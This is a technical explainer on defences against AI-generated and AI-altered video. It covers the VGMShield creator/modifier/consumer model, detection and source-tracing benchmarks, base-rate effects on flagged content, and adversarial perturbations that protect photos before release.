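# Creators, modifiers and consumers: a three-party model of harm from AI-altered media, and where defences act

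## The three parties and the defences at each link

In the three-party model of harm from AI-altered media, a creator publishes the original material, a modifier turns it into something deceptive, and a consumer believes it. *VGMShield* (Pang, Zhang and Wang, 2024), a paper on the misuse of video generators, introduced the model with an example. Someone photographs a snowy road and posts the picture to warn other people to take care. Someone else feeds the photo to a video generator and gets a clip of a car crash, which frightens the people who come across it.

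The person who posted the warning is the creator, the party who publishes the original photo, video or recording, usually for a harmless purpose. Pang and colleagues have photographers and journalists in mind. The modifier turns that material into harmful content using a generative model, a program trained on large collections of images, video or sound to produce new ones. The consumer sees or hears the result and may believe it.

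The creator is optional in the paper's model, which includes original content only "(optionally)", since several of the generators tested produce a video from a typed description alone. A generated video of a crash on an invented road could frighten people as much as an altered picture of a real one, but there would be no photographer who might have protected the original.

Something similar to the snowy-road story happened in Lancaster, England, in December 2025. After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake, a picture that appeared to show major damage to a bridge spread on social media. The consumer was Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail tracks. It stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while it carried out safety inspections, delaying 32 services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). It is less clear whether there was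 a creator. 1News calls the picture a manipulated photo in its headline, which implies an original. But the transport minister Lord Hendy called it AI-generated in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), and a generated picture need not have an original.

Real cases usually involve more parties than these three. The toolmaker is the company or group that builds or runs the generative model. The distributor is the platform, carrier or publisher that delivers the content to consumers. The depicted person is the one whose face, body or voice appears in the content, and may or may not be its creator. Pang and colleagues give none of them a separate role.

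### How a still photo becomes a video

Most current systems for image-to-video generation, which produces a video from one still image, are diffusion models. They work by removing noise, and they learn to do this from ordinary footage. *Image-to-Video Diffusion* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the technique, describes a common training method in which developers use the first frame of a clip as the still image and train the model to produce the remaining frames. Many early systems relied on WebVid-10M, a collection of 10 million captioned clips.

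A program called an encoder first squeezes each clip into a much smaller block of numbers, which saves computing. The developers then mix random noise into the block, something like static on an old television, and train a neural network to predict the noise they added. The noisy block is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $z_0$ is the compressed clip, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is a number between 1 and 0 that shrinks as the step $t$ goes up. When $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the clip plus 0.6 times the noise. Near zero, almost nothing of the clip remains. Training adjusts the network until the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise is as small as the developers can get it. Because the network also receives the first frame, and often the caption, it picks up what sort of motion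 tends to follow from a given picture.

The modifier makes the crash video from the snowy-road photo and a line of text, such as "a car skids and hits the barrier". The encoder compresses the photo. The program fills a video-sized block with pure noise and feeds it to the network together with the compressed photo. The network predicts the noise, and the program removes some of it. These two steps repeat until the block is clean, and a decoder then turns it into frames. In older designs, some layers of the network process each frame separately while others connect the frames across time, so that the car stays the same car throughout the video. Newer designs cut the compressed video into small patches and process them together.

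The line of text lets the modifier specify what happens in the video. A model that accepts only an image, such as Stable Video Diffusion, can animate the scene, but the modifier cannot ask it for a crash. Wang and colleagues note this limit for image-only models in general.

The open models available to Pang and colleagues in early 2024 made clips of two to four seconds, often with distorted people and objects. Generators have improved a great deal since. Retta (2026), in *How does AI video generation work?*, written for the toolmaker Runway, reports a company study in which over 90% of participants could not reliably distinguish clips made by Runway's Gen-4.5 model from real footage when judging five-second videos one at a time. Developers also build image-to-video models to preserve the look of the original photo, so in the snowy-road case, a local resident who checks whether the road in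 the clip exists will find that it does.

### Following the photo through the defences

Pang and colleagues proposed three defences: detection and source tracing for the consumer, and a way of protecting images before release for the creator. Their July 2025 revision, which added Baicheng Chen as an author, keeps the same three. Signed records and watermarks, which they did not build, cover other points in the chain.

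A common way to sort these methods is by timing. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Defenses against AI-generated Visual Media*, call detection passive because it starts after the fake is released, and disruption and watermarking proactive because they come before the fake is released. But in the snowy-road story, both the photo and the fake are released, and the creator controls only the photo's release.

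Before posting the photo, a cautious creator can add a protective perturbation, a small change meant to stop generative models from processing the image properly. In the VGMShield version, the change targets the encoders, which compress the image. A driver looking at the photo still sees a snowy road, but the photo's compressed form no longer resembles the road and may resemble something else. If the method works, the resulting video looks wrong.

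She can also attach a provenance record, a signed statement of where the file came from and how it was edited. Anyone can use the signature to check that the statement has not changed since she signed it. The modifier can still take a screenshot of the photo, which leaves the record behind, but a suspicious viewer who finds the signed original can compare the crash video with it.

The toolmaker can act next by adding a watermark, a signal hidden in the content that a matching decoder can read. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that a toolmaker can add one during generation or afterwards, either to mark the output as AI-made or to identify the model. If the modifier makes the crash video on a service that does this, the clip carries the mark from the start. But a modifier who runs an open model at home can skip the watermarking.

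Once the clip is circulating, the consumer can use detection to judge from the file alone whether AI generated or altered the content. A newsroom or distributor can run the same check on the consumer's behalf. Source tracing means working out which model, service or person produced the clip. The VGMShield tracer does the narrowest version of this, picking the most likely generator from those whose output it was trained on.

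In October 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a video of a large ship disappearing under a huge wave. Two detection tools, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, rated it as likely AI-generated, and Hive Moderation also identified ByteDance's Seedance2 model as the probable source. Lead Stories found copies with an AI label going back to at least March 2026, but the video's creator remains unknown.

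A licence from the creator, or a consent form from a depicted person, can record which uses they agreed to. Someone who posts a road warning presumably wants people to share it, but that doesn't mean they agreed to anyone altering it to show a fake crash.

| Defence | Who applies it | When it acts | Which question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective perturbation | Creator | Added before release; takes effect during generation | None; its purpose is to spoil the fake |
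| Provenance record | Creator, or the maker of a camera or editing program | Before release, and at each recorded edit | What is its history? |
| Watermark on generated content | Toolmaker | During generation or just after | Is it synthetic? What made it? |
| Detection | Consumer, newsroom or distributor | After circulation | Is it synthetic? |
| Source tracing | Consumer, newsroom or investigator | After circulation | What made it? |
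| Licence or consent record | Creator or depicted person | Agreed before use; checked after circulation | Was the use permitted? |

### Four questions with separate answers

A high detector score on the crash video gives a journalist evidence for only one claim about it. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) organise the field around this point in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review by researchers at Tencent. They examine which claim each method can support, and they treat synthetic origin, source, recorded history and permission separately because each rests on different evidence.

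A high detection score is evidence that a clip is synthetic, but it doesn't identify the source. A watermark can establish which service generated this version, but the person who posted the clip may not be the one who generated it, and people share accounts or lose control of them. A watermark also doesn't show that the publisher had permission. Jia and colleagues describe a generated advertisement whose invisible watermark matches a signed record at the service that produced it. The match identifies the service, but the advertiser may still have had no right to publish the advertisement.

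Signed histories have a similar limit. A valid record on the original photo shows that nobody has tampered with the record, but not that the road was dangerous that morning or that every edit was recorded.

Jia and colleagues count an item as synthetic, for a given question, only when a generative step materially changed the thing the question is about. In the crash video, the road's appearance comes from a camera and the collision comes from a model. The clip may serve about as well as the photo for someone who wants to know which road it is, but it is a fabrication for someone who wants to know whether anybody was hurt. A single "AI-generated" label covers both cases and helps with only one of them, which is why the review argues for keeping evidence attached to the region or stretch of video it describes.

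Missing evidence is also easy to misread. A clip may have no provenance record because nobody issued one or because a platform stripped it out. A record can also be present but no longer valid. Treating all three cases as "no credential" would cast suspicion on every photographer whose camera does not sign pictures. A detector's finding no sign of AI is also weak evidence, since the clip may come from a generator the detector was not trained on.

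Whether a detector score is strong enough evidence depends on how it will be used. Jia and colleagues would use a score to decide which clips a reviewer looks at first, but consider it far too weak to support a public accusation. On that view, Lead Stories had good grounds to call the ship video AI-generated, because two tools and a trail of labelled copies supported the verdict, but it had no grounds to blame anyone in particular.

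### An earlier trio: publisher, reposter, manipulator

A few months before VGMShield, *SepMark* (Wu, Liao and Ou, 2023) described a different set of three parties for face deepfakes, using names common in cryptography. Alice is a trustworthy publisher who embeds her identity in a photo of a face before posting it. Bob reposts the photo without meaningful changes. Eve manipulates the face to distort the truth.

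Bob is hard to tell from Eve because he changes the file too. Reposting can compress a picture, resize it or shift its contrast. Wu, Liao and Ou use one watermark with two decoders. The Tracer is robust enough to read the mark from both Bob's copy and Eve's. The Detector reads it correctly from Bob's copy but incorrectly from Eve's. If the two readings agree, the face is genuine and comes from Alice. If they disagree, someone has altered the face since Alice marked it, but the Tracer's reading still identifies her, so a checker can ask her for the original.

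All of this depends on Alice having marked the picture before Eve got it. If she did not, or if Eve started from a text description and there was no Alice, a viewer has only the file to judge by.

Alice matches the creator and Eve the modifier. Bob has no counterpart in VGMShield, and the consumer has none among SepMark's three characters, although Wu and colleagues expect any individual or social network to be able to run the check. The difference seems to follow from what each group built. Watermark designers need a harmless reposter to test whether the mark survives reposting, while detector designers need someone at the receiving end because a detector works on whatever file arrives.

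The terms creator, modifier and consumer are best read as Pang and colleagues' working scheme, not as standard vocabulary. Deng and colleagues sort defences by when they act, and Jia and colleagues sort them by the claim they support. Pang and colleagues' scheme covers generators that start from an image or from text, but excludes models that edit existing footage. Applying the roles to edited photos and cloned voices goes beyond what they proposed, although in those cases too one person publishes the material, another alters it and a third believes it.

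## Detecting a fake video and tracing it to a model

The consumer of a suspicious video usually has only the file to examine. Pang and colleagues built a detector and a source tracer for that situation in early 2024. Both reuse networks that other researchers had trained to recognise what happens in ordinary footage.

The idea was that such a network has to detect shapes and how they change from frame to frame, and that the generators of the time got those changes wrong. Pang and colleagues tried three of these networks, called backbones because the rest of the system sits on top of them. I3D runs small filters across the picture and through time. X-CLIP adapts a network that matches pictures with captions so that it also passes information between frames. VideoMAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of videos, which forced it to learn how objects move. I3D and VideoMAE take 16 frames from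 a video, and X-CLIP takes eight.

The backbone turns those frames into a list of numbers, and a small classifier turns the list into a verdict:

$$f(x) = w(\varepsilon(x))$$

Here $x$ is the video, $\varepsilon$ is the backbone and $w$ is the classifier. Pang and colleagues froze the backbone (kept its weights fixed) and trained only the classifier. This takes little compute, but it works only if the backbone's output already contains some trace of the generator's mistakes.

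The researchers made the fakes with seven open models. Two of these, I2VGen-XL and VideoCrafter, can work with or without a starting image, so there are nine generation tasks, five starting from text and four from an image. For each task, the researchers made 1,000 videos from each of two collections of captioned clips, WebVid-10M and InternVid, or 18,000 fakes in all. They gave the generator the first frame of a real video, its caption, or both. Without this pairing, a detector trained on real videos of animals and fake videos of cars could score well just by telling animals from cars.

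### Four tests, from easy to realistic

How well the detector does depends on what its user knows beforehand. Someone checking the snowy-road crash video might know which generator the modifier probably used, or what sort of picture the modifier started from, or both, or neither. Pang and colleagues tested all four combinations. These are the results for VideoMAE, their best backbone, on videos made from InternVid:

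| Setting | Source material known? | Generator known? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted detection | Yes | Yes | 0.91 to 0.995 |
| D-blind | No | Yes | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| M-blind | Yes | No | 0.58 to 0.95 |
| Open detection | No | No | 0.59 and 0.73 |

"Known" here means the training set contained examples of the same kind. To simulate unknown material, the researchers trained on one collection and tested on the other. To simulate an unknown generator, they trained a detector only on the output of I2VGen-XL's image mode and tested it on the other eight tasks. It did very well on some of them, scoring 0.95 on Hotshot-XL, but scored 0.59 on Stable Video Diffusion and 0.58 on LaVie, a text-to-video model.

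Open detection is the setting closest to real life. Pang and colleagues trained on WebVid-based fakes from seven of the nine tasks and tested on InternVid-based fakes from the other two. The method scored 0.59 on Stable Video Diffusion and 0.73 on LaVie. They concluded that it works for any data and any model, given enough training data.

That claim is hard to accept when the scores are compared with guessing. If real and fake clips are equally common in the test, as the pairing suggests, random guessing would score 0.5. The detector would be wrong on 41 of every 100 clips in the Stable Video Diffusion test and 27 of every 100 in the LaVie test, compared with 50 for guessing.

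The researchers picked these two generators because they had been difficult in the earlier tests, and the average over all nine tasks might have been much better. But a modifier also chooses the generator, and one who wants to avoid detection has good reason to choose a difficult one.

The paper's explanation for the open results is that a wider range of training fakes helps. Accuracy on LaVie fits this, rising from 0.58 to 0.73 when the training set went from one generation task to seven, but accuracy on Stable Video Diffusion stayed at 0.59. It had been 0.71 when the detector trained on fakes that Stable Video Diffusion had generated from other material, so at least for this model, training on the right generator mattered a lot.

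In the abstract of the first version, Pang and colleagues claimed "nearly perfect accuracy" for both detection and tracing, which fairly describes VideoMAE's results in the easiest setting. They changed this to "over 90% accuracy" in the July 2025 revision, which is still far above the open-detection results in the first version.

The researchers also used Grad-CAM, a technique that colours the parts of a picture that contributed most to a detector's verdict. In one fake, the I3D detector's coloured area stayed on a fence, while the VideoMAE detector's moved from the fence to a person's distorted legs. In another, it settled on a drain that changed shape between frames. Early-2024 generators made these mistakes, and Pang and colleagues expected their tools to need refinement as generators improved.

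### The same backbones on newer generators

Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, ran a much larger version of the unknown-generator test. Their benchmark, AIGVDBench, has more than 440,000 videos and covers 31 generators, 20 open and 11 closed (only the company can run a closed model directly). They evaluated 33 detectors, usually training each on the output of one open model, Open-Sora, and testing it on all the others. They converted every video to the same compression standard to stop detectors from relying on file formats.

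Researchers evaluate most detectors by AUC, the area under a curve that plots fakes caught against false alarms. It equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. An AUC under 50% means the detector tends to rank real videos as more suspicious than fakes.

VideoMAE scored 98.85 on Open-Sora, the model it had trained on. It averaged 74.52 over the 20 open generators and 57.66 over the closed ones, and scored only 31.91 on Jimeng, a closed Chinese service. I3D did better, averaging 82.99 and 61.18, which reverses the order that Pang and colleagues found. The number of frames may help explain the reversal. Ma and colleagues used eight frames per video, half as many as VideoMAE had in the earlier experiments, and Pang and colleagues had partly attributed its success to the extra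 frames.

The best results came from methods designed for still images. Effort averaged 94.05 on closed generators, and one version of ForgeLens averaged 91.82 on open ones. This is some evidence against the idea behind VGMShield, since a method that checks frames one at a time cannot use motion.

General-purpose vision-language models did badly. LLaVA-v1.5 scored exactly 50% on every generator, which a model would get by giving the same answer every time. DeepSeek-VL2 scored 75% on the closed-generator test but only 52% on the open-generator test.

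Ma and colleagues trained three detectors on videos from one generator at a time and tested them on videos from the others. Detection scores tended to be lower for higher-quality generators, but not consistently. VideoCrafter was the easiest generator to detect for two of the three detectors, but not for I3D. The benchmark excludes Veo 3 and Sora 2, two of the strongest generators of its time, because the researchers lacked access in their region and already had too much work.

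Other researchers have tried to build tests from difficult videos only. *AEGIS* (Li, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) is a benchmark with a subset of especially realistic fakes. *GenVideoLens* (2026), a rival benchmark, objects that this subset was chosen using the judgment of a single model, Qwen2.5-VL. The objection looks stronger given that three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL averaged between 50% and 58% on AIGVDBench. If a model can barely tell real from fake, the videos that fool it may not be unusually hard for other models. *GenVideoLens* instead selects highly deceptive videos and scores models on 15 aspects of authenticity.

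### Getting more out of a frozen backbone

*Rethinking the Readout* (Cui, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that networks trained on video lose to methods that look at single frames because of the step between the backbone and the classifier. A backbone such as VideoMAE divides each frame into patches and describes each patch with its own numbers. The usual next step is to average over all the patches. This suits the backbone's original job of recognising, for example, that a clip shows tennis, where a flicker in one corner doesn't matter, but it can hide the flicker that a detector needs to find.

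Cui and colleagues start from the change in each patch between one frame and the next:

$$v_t^{(p)} = z_{t+1}^{(p)} - z_t^{(p)}$$

where $z_t^{(p)}$ is the description of patch $p$ at time $t$. Suppose that one number in this description goes up by 1 in one patch and down by 1 in another. The average change is zero, as if nothing had happened. If the program drops the minus signs before averaging, the result is 1, and the movement stays visible:

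$$r_t = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\left|v_t^{(p)}\right|$$

with $P$ the number of patches. They measured the effect on 63,000 test videos. Before averaging, the changes in generated videos had about 80% of the energy of those in real ones. After ordinary averaging the figure was 87%, so a good part of the difference had gone.

Their replacement step combines this quantity with a second one that gives more weight to patches that stand out. It adds about half a million trainable parameters, roughly 0.57% of the backbone's size, and the backbone stays frozen, as in VGMShield. With this step, the detector reached an average AUC of 95.28 on AIGVDBench's open generators, compared with 88.34 for VideoMAE with the standard averaging step, even though the researchers retrained the whole VideoMAE network.

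Both of those figures come from training on three generators, all of which also appear in the test. *TRACE* (Cao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) later trained the same method on Open-Sora alone, and it scored 81.82 on open generators and 75.03 on closed ones. Most of the drop probably comes from the narrower training set, though some may come from differences in how the two groups ran the method.

### Using a generator as the detector

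Cao and colleagues' own method, TRACE, replaces the video-recognition backbone with a video generator, Wan2.2. This model uses flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method. Here too, developers mix clean video with noise during training,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

and the network learns the direction that leads between noise and video. This direction is known as the velocity, although it has nothing to do with movement on screen.

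To test a video, TRACE samples frames, compresses them and adds noise at five low levels, including zero. It runs the generator's network once at each level and records the response without generating anything. Real videos tend to produce smaller responses than fakes. TRACE also compares the responses of neighbouring frames, then passes the responses and comparisons to a classifier. During training, an extra rule pulls real videos towards a common centre and pushes fakes away from it. This is meant to teach the detector what real footage has in common, since a detector that learns the quirks of Open-Sora will be of little use on videos from other generators.

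TRACE trained on 14,000 real videos and 14,000 from Open-Sora. The table compares its results with those of the other detectors on AIGVDBench.

| Detector | Fakes used in training | AUC, open generators | AUC, closed generators | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | Open-Sora | 74.52 | 57.66 | Ma and colleagues |
| I3D | Open-Sora | 82.99 | 61.18 | Ma and colleagues |
| Effort | Open-Sora | 87.49 | 94.05 | Ma and colleagues |
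| ForgeLens (best version) | Open-Sora | 91.82 | 85.03 | Ma and colleagues |
| Frozen VideoMAE, new averaging step | Three generators | 95.28 | Not reported | Cui and colleagues |
| Frozen VideoMAE, new averaging step | Open-Sora | 81.82 | 75.03 | Cao and colleagues |
| TRACE | Open-Sora | 97.95 | 95.11 | Cao and colleagues |

Cao and colleagues report that TRACE leads its strongest rival by about 13 points on open generators and 17 on closed ones, but they don't compare it with Effort or ForgeLens. Its lead over the scores Ma and colleagues published for those two is about 6 points on open generators and only 1 on closed ones. This comparison is rough because the two groups got somewhat different scores even for detectors both tested. Still, TRACE is the only detector in the table that does very well on both halves of the benchmark after training on a single generator.

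TRACE is weaker on some generators than its averages suggest. Its lowest score on closed generators was 81.52, for the original Sora. Its lowest on open generators was 84.11, for Wan 2.1, an earlier model from the same family as the one inside TRACE. The closed version of Wan had the second-lowest score among closed generators. Perhaps a Wan network responds less strongly to videos from related models, though two scores are limited evidence. Jia and colleagues argue that a detector should be judged by its worst result among the conditions it will meet, and by that standard TRACE is good but some way from solving the problem.

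Cao and colleagues also tested TRACE on six other collections of videos, and it came first on four. It still outperformed the detectors they compared it with when the videos were JPEG-compressed, blurred or resized.

Videos on social media go through worse than that. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested detectors on fabricated footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies, and found that they failed to generalise across realistic clips and became less reliable as the clips spread. Similarly, for still images, Jia and colleagues list a detector called DRCT that was right on 89.6% of a test set overall but on only 64.3% of the images that had been digitised a second time, as happens when someone photographs a screen.

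### Which model made it?

Pang and colleagues built their source tracer in the same way as the detector, but with nine possible answers instead of two, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. With VideoMAE as the backbone, the tracer was right 97% of the time when the test videos came from the same collection as the training videos, and 90% when they came from the other one. With I3D, accuracy was a little over 60% and about 50%, respectively. With X-CLIP, it was between 20% and 26%, which the researchers attribute to X-CLIP using only eight frames.

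Generators leave recognisable traces, most of which persist when the subject of the video changes. Grad-CAM gave some idea of what these traces were. It highlighted people's upper bodies in videos from Stable Video Diffusion, which tended to distort them, and the background in videos from I2VGen-XL, which tended to blur it.

The 90% figure is for a closed test, however. The training set included fakes from all nine generation tasks, and every test video came from one of those nine. The tracer has no "none of these" option, so it will assign a clip from a tenth generator, or a real video, to one of the nine. Pang and colleagues suggest that the tracer could work in an "open-world context", but only the source material was new in their test. The detector's test was harder in this respect, because two of its four settings involved generators that were missing from its training set.

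Later work traces videos to a longer list of candidates. *SAGA* (Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025), a project by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, YouTube and Google DeepMind, covers 19 generators, with real footage as a twentieth category. Videos with a known source are much harder to collect than videos known only to be fake, so the researchers train in two stages, first on a large number of videos marked only as real or fake, then on the 0.5% of examples that also carry a source label.

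The second stage compares videos in threes. The program takes one video $a$, a second video $p$ from the same generator and a third video $n$ from a different one. The penalty is

$$\max\left(0,\ \|a-p\|^2 - \|a-n\|^2 + \alpha\right)$$

where the letters stand for each video's list of numbers and $\alpha$ is a safety margin. The penalty disappears once the video from the other generator is further away than the one from the same generator by at least that margin. The choice of the third video matters a great deal. When the program always picked the nearest video from the wrong generator, the hardest case available, accuracy was 94.99%. With a common method that skips the very hardest cases, it was 70.31%. Using all the labels, in a single stage of training, raised it to 97.41%.

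SAGA still had difficulty with some generators. With the small set of labels, it identified only 57% of DynamiCrafter videos. It identified 73% of Sora videos with the small set and 60% with all the labels. That drop is weak evidence of a real decline, because the test appears to have had only about 15 Sora videos (all the Sora percentages in the paper are multiples of one fifteenth).

SAGA can also give a less specific answer, such as the team that developed the generator. This is useful when two generators are too similar to tell apart confidently. It identified the correct team 97.77% of the time.

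For generators missing from the training set, Kundu and colleagues' evidence is a set of plots in which each point is a video. Several of these generators formed their own clusters, which is encouraging because a program might be able to detect that a cluster is new. But they don't report how often SAGA would correctly answer "unknown generator".

SAGA did face unfamiliar generators as a plain real-or-fake detector. Trained on ten generators and tested on nine others, it was right 99.86% of the time. On a separate dataset, it was right 95.39% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with the much lower scores most detectors got on AIGVDBench. SAGA may be a better detector, and it trained on ten generators while those detectors trained on one. The datasets may also differ in ways unrelated to generation. Jia and colleagues warn that a detector can learn how someone assembled a dataset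 or processed its files.

### Tracing by looking for the closest match

A tracer like SAGA needs retraining whenever a new generator comes out. *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating the task as a search. The program keeps a library of reference videos from each generator, finds the one most similar to a new video, and reports which generator made that reference video. Adding a generator takes a few sample videos and no training.

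The search has to ignore what the video is about, or a clip of a speeding car would match other clips of cars. The program therefore isolates fine detail that viewers hardly notice. It converts each frame to colour channels chosen to bring out that detail, rounds the values at four levels of coarseness and subtracts the rounded frame from the original, leaving mostly a faint pattern. The program blends this pattern with its changes between frames and a little of the original picture, then feeds the result to a standard video-recognition network. The network's output serves as the fingerprint.

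Cheng and colleagues tested this on videos from *GenVidBench* (2025), a dataset that has since grown to 6.78 million videos from 11 generators. They used eight generators plus real footage. With 100 reference videos per source, the closest match came from the right source 84.6% of the time. With ten it was 68.0%, and with one it was 32.8%, so a generator that came out yesterday would be hard to trace until someone had collected a fair number of samples. (The paper's abstract gives 20.5% as the accuracy. That is actually the lead over the next best method, in percentage points.)

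Heavier compression lowered the score from 84.6 to 71.1, and cropping away half of the frame lowered it to 67.8. Both are very common when people repost videos.

Cheng and colleagues call their approach open-set, meaning that it can handle new sources. The design makes these easy to add to the library, but every video in the test came from a source already there. A video from any other source would still have a closest match, so the program would need a rule for deciding when that match is not close enough. The program assigned about 40% of real videos to some generator, which suggests that such a rule would be hard to set.

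Even a correct match names only the software, as a toolmaker's watermark would, and finding the person who used it takes other evidence.

### How many flagged videos are fake?

Benchmarks such as AIGVDBench contain about as many fakes as real videos. Fakes probably make up a much smaller share of all the uploads a distributor scans, so at the same error rates, a larger share of the videos a detector flags would be real.

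Suppose that 1% of videos are synthetic, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 10,000 videos, 100 are synthetic and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 real ones. Only about 48% of the 189 flagged videos are synthetic, so more than half of the flags are against people whose videos are real.

The general formula is

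$$P(\text{synthetic} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi\, s}{\pi\, s + (1-\pi)\, f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of videos that are synthetic, $s$ is the share of synthetic videos that the detector catches and $f$ is the false-positive rate. With the figures above,

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.48$$

If half of the videos were synthetic, as in a typical benchmark, 99% of the videos flagged by the same detector would actually be synthetic.

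A false-positive rate of 1% is also better than many of these tools achieve. Cao and colleagues report TRACE's accuracy at a threshold that flags 5% of real videos. On closed generators, accuracy was 92.03%, which implies that it caught about 89% of the fakes. If 1% of uploads were synthetic, only about 15% of the videos it flagged at that threshold would be fake. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more fakes.

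The search method of Cheng and colleagues is a more extreme case. Its average accuracy as a detector is 91.0%, but eight of the ten groups of videos in that average are fakes. On the two groups of real videos, its accuracy was 55.3% and 67.8%, so it would wrongly flag close to four in ten real videos. If 1% of uploads were synthetic, about one in 40 flagged videos would be fake.

A detector's flags are more often correct in a newsroom, because people mostly send it videos that already seem suspicious. If 30% of those videos are synthetic, about 97% of the ones flagged by the detector in the first example would be synthetic.

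A second detector can also help. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will flag 81 of the 90 fakes and only about one of the 99 real videos, so nearly everything both flag will be fake. But detectors often rely on similar clues, and Jia and colleagues caution that two results that look independent can both be wrong. Both detectors might well misclassify a blurry, heavily compressed phone video, for example.

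The order of the steps also matters. If the distributor in the first example sent all 189 flagged videos to the VGMShield tracer, the tracer would name a generator for each one, including the 99 that somebody filmed with a camera.

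## Protecting a photo before it is published

Detection and source tracing begin once a fake is circulating, but a protective perturbation has to be in the photo before the creator posts it. Pang and colleagues proposed one in VGMShield, and several research groups have since built others for newer generators.

### How a small change misleads a model

The technique comes from a discovery that researchers long treated as a security problem. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples.

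Standard software can calculate how a network's output would change if each colour value in a picture went up or down slightly. These numbers are called the gradient. A photo of 1,024 by 576 pixels has about 1.8 million colour values, so adjusting each one slightly in the direction the gradient indicates can change the output a great deal, even though no single adjustment is visible.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, survey the protective uses of this weakness. The person changing the picture is now its owner, and the model's failure is the goal. The owner releases an altered picture $x'$ in place of the original $x$, and it should satisfy two conditions:

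$$d(x, x') \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(g(x')) \ne y$$

Here $d$ measures the visible difference and $\epsilon$ is the most the owner will accept. $F$ is the unwanted program, $y$ is the output its user wants, and $g$ is any processing of the file in between, such as compression. The same template covers changes that hide a face from recognition services and changes that make a photo useless as training data.

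A perturbation calculated on one model often also works against a model someone else trained. The creator depends on this because she seldom knows which generator a modifier will use.

### VGMShield's directed and undirected versions

Pang and colleagues calculated their perturbations on Stable Video Diffusion, which processes the input photo with two encoders. $E_1$ summarises what the photo shows and comes from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. $E_2$ compresses the photo. The researchers treat $E_2$ as the encoder that captures motion, although it comes from a still-image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1.

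In the directed version, the creator picks a second picture, $x_{\text{target}}$, and the program makes the encoders' output for the protected photo resemble their output for that picture:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|E_1(x') - E_1(x_{\text{target}})\|_1 + \lambda_1 \|E_2(x') - E_2(x_{\text{target}})\|_1 + \lambda_2 \left[ \|x' - x\|_2 + L_{\text{lpips}}(x', x) \right]$$

The first term sums the differences between the two summaries, and the second sums the differences between the compressed forms. The bracketed terms keep the protected photo close to the original. They are the pixel difference and LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to people. The researchers set both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to 1.

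Traces of the target can show up in the protected photo, so Pang and colleagues recommend a target with much the same scene but a different main object. For the snowy-road photo, that might be a similar landscape with a barn in place of the road.

The undirected version needs no target. It pushes the encoders' output as far as possible from their output for the original photo:

$$\max_{x'} \; \|E_1(x') - E_1(x)\|_1 + \lambda_1 \|E_2(x') - E_2(x)\|_1 - \lambda_2 \left[ \|x' - x\|_2 + L_{\text{lpips}}(x', x) \right]$$

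Both versions work in small steps. For the directed version, each round is

$$x^{*} = x'_i - \mu \,\text{sgn}(\nabla L), \qquad x'_{i+1} = x + \text{clip}(x^{*} - x,\, -\eta,\, \eta)$$

where $L$ is the objective and $\nabla L$ its gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so each colour value moves by a fixed step $\mu$, which is 1/255, or one brightness level. The clip then cuts back any value that has strayed too far from the original. The undirected version uses a plus sign, because it maximises.

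The pixel budget $\eta$ limits how far each colour value can change. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so with a budget of 8/255, a value of 120 stays between 112 and 128. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the value reaches the edge of that range after eight rounds.

Pang and colleagues tested four budgets on Stable Video Diffusion and two commercial services, Gen-2 and Pika. The table shows where they recorded a success.

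| Version | Generator | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | Stable Video Diffusion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Directed | Gen-2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Directed | Pika | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Undirected | Stable Video Diffusion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undirected | Gen-2 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Undirected | Pika | No | No | No | Yes |

An earlier approach, developed for still-image generators, worked only on Gen-2, and only at the largest budget. VGMShield's results seem impressive at first glance, since the researchers had no access to the inner workings of Gen-2 or Pika.

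The evidence is very thin, though. The paper marks each result with a tick or a cross, but doesn't state the rule for awarding a tick or how many pictures were tested. All the outcomes it describes involve one picture of a rocket. On Stable Video Diffusion, the protected rocket hung in mid-air while the clouds moved behind it. On Gen-2, the directed version also stopped the rocket, but the undirected version left its flight largely unchanged and distorted the launch base. On Pika, the rocket hardly moved even without protection, so the directed version succeeded only in freezing the smoke.

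Zhang and colleagues compare protections along three axes. Transferability describes the researchers' access to the model they test against. The easiest test uses the model they used to make the protection, and the hardest uses one they cannot inspect. Adaptability describes the changes a protected file has survived, from none, to routine handling such as compression, to deliberate countermeasures. Deployment readiness describes whether the protection has been tested in a laboratory, on outside services or in sustained everyday use.

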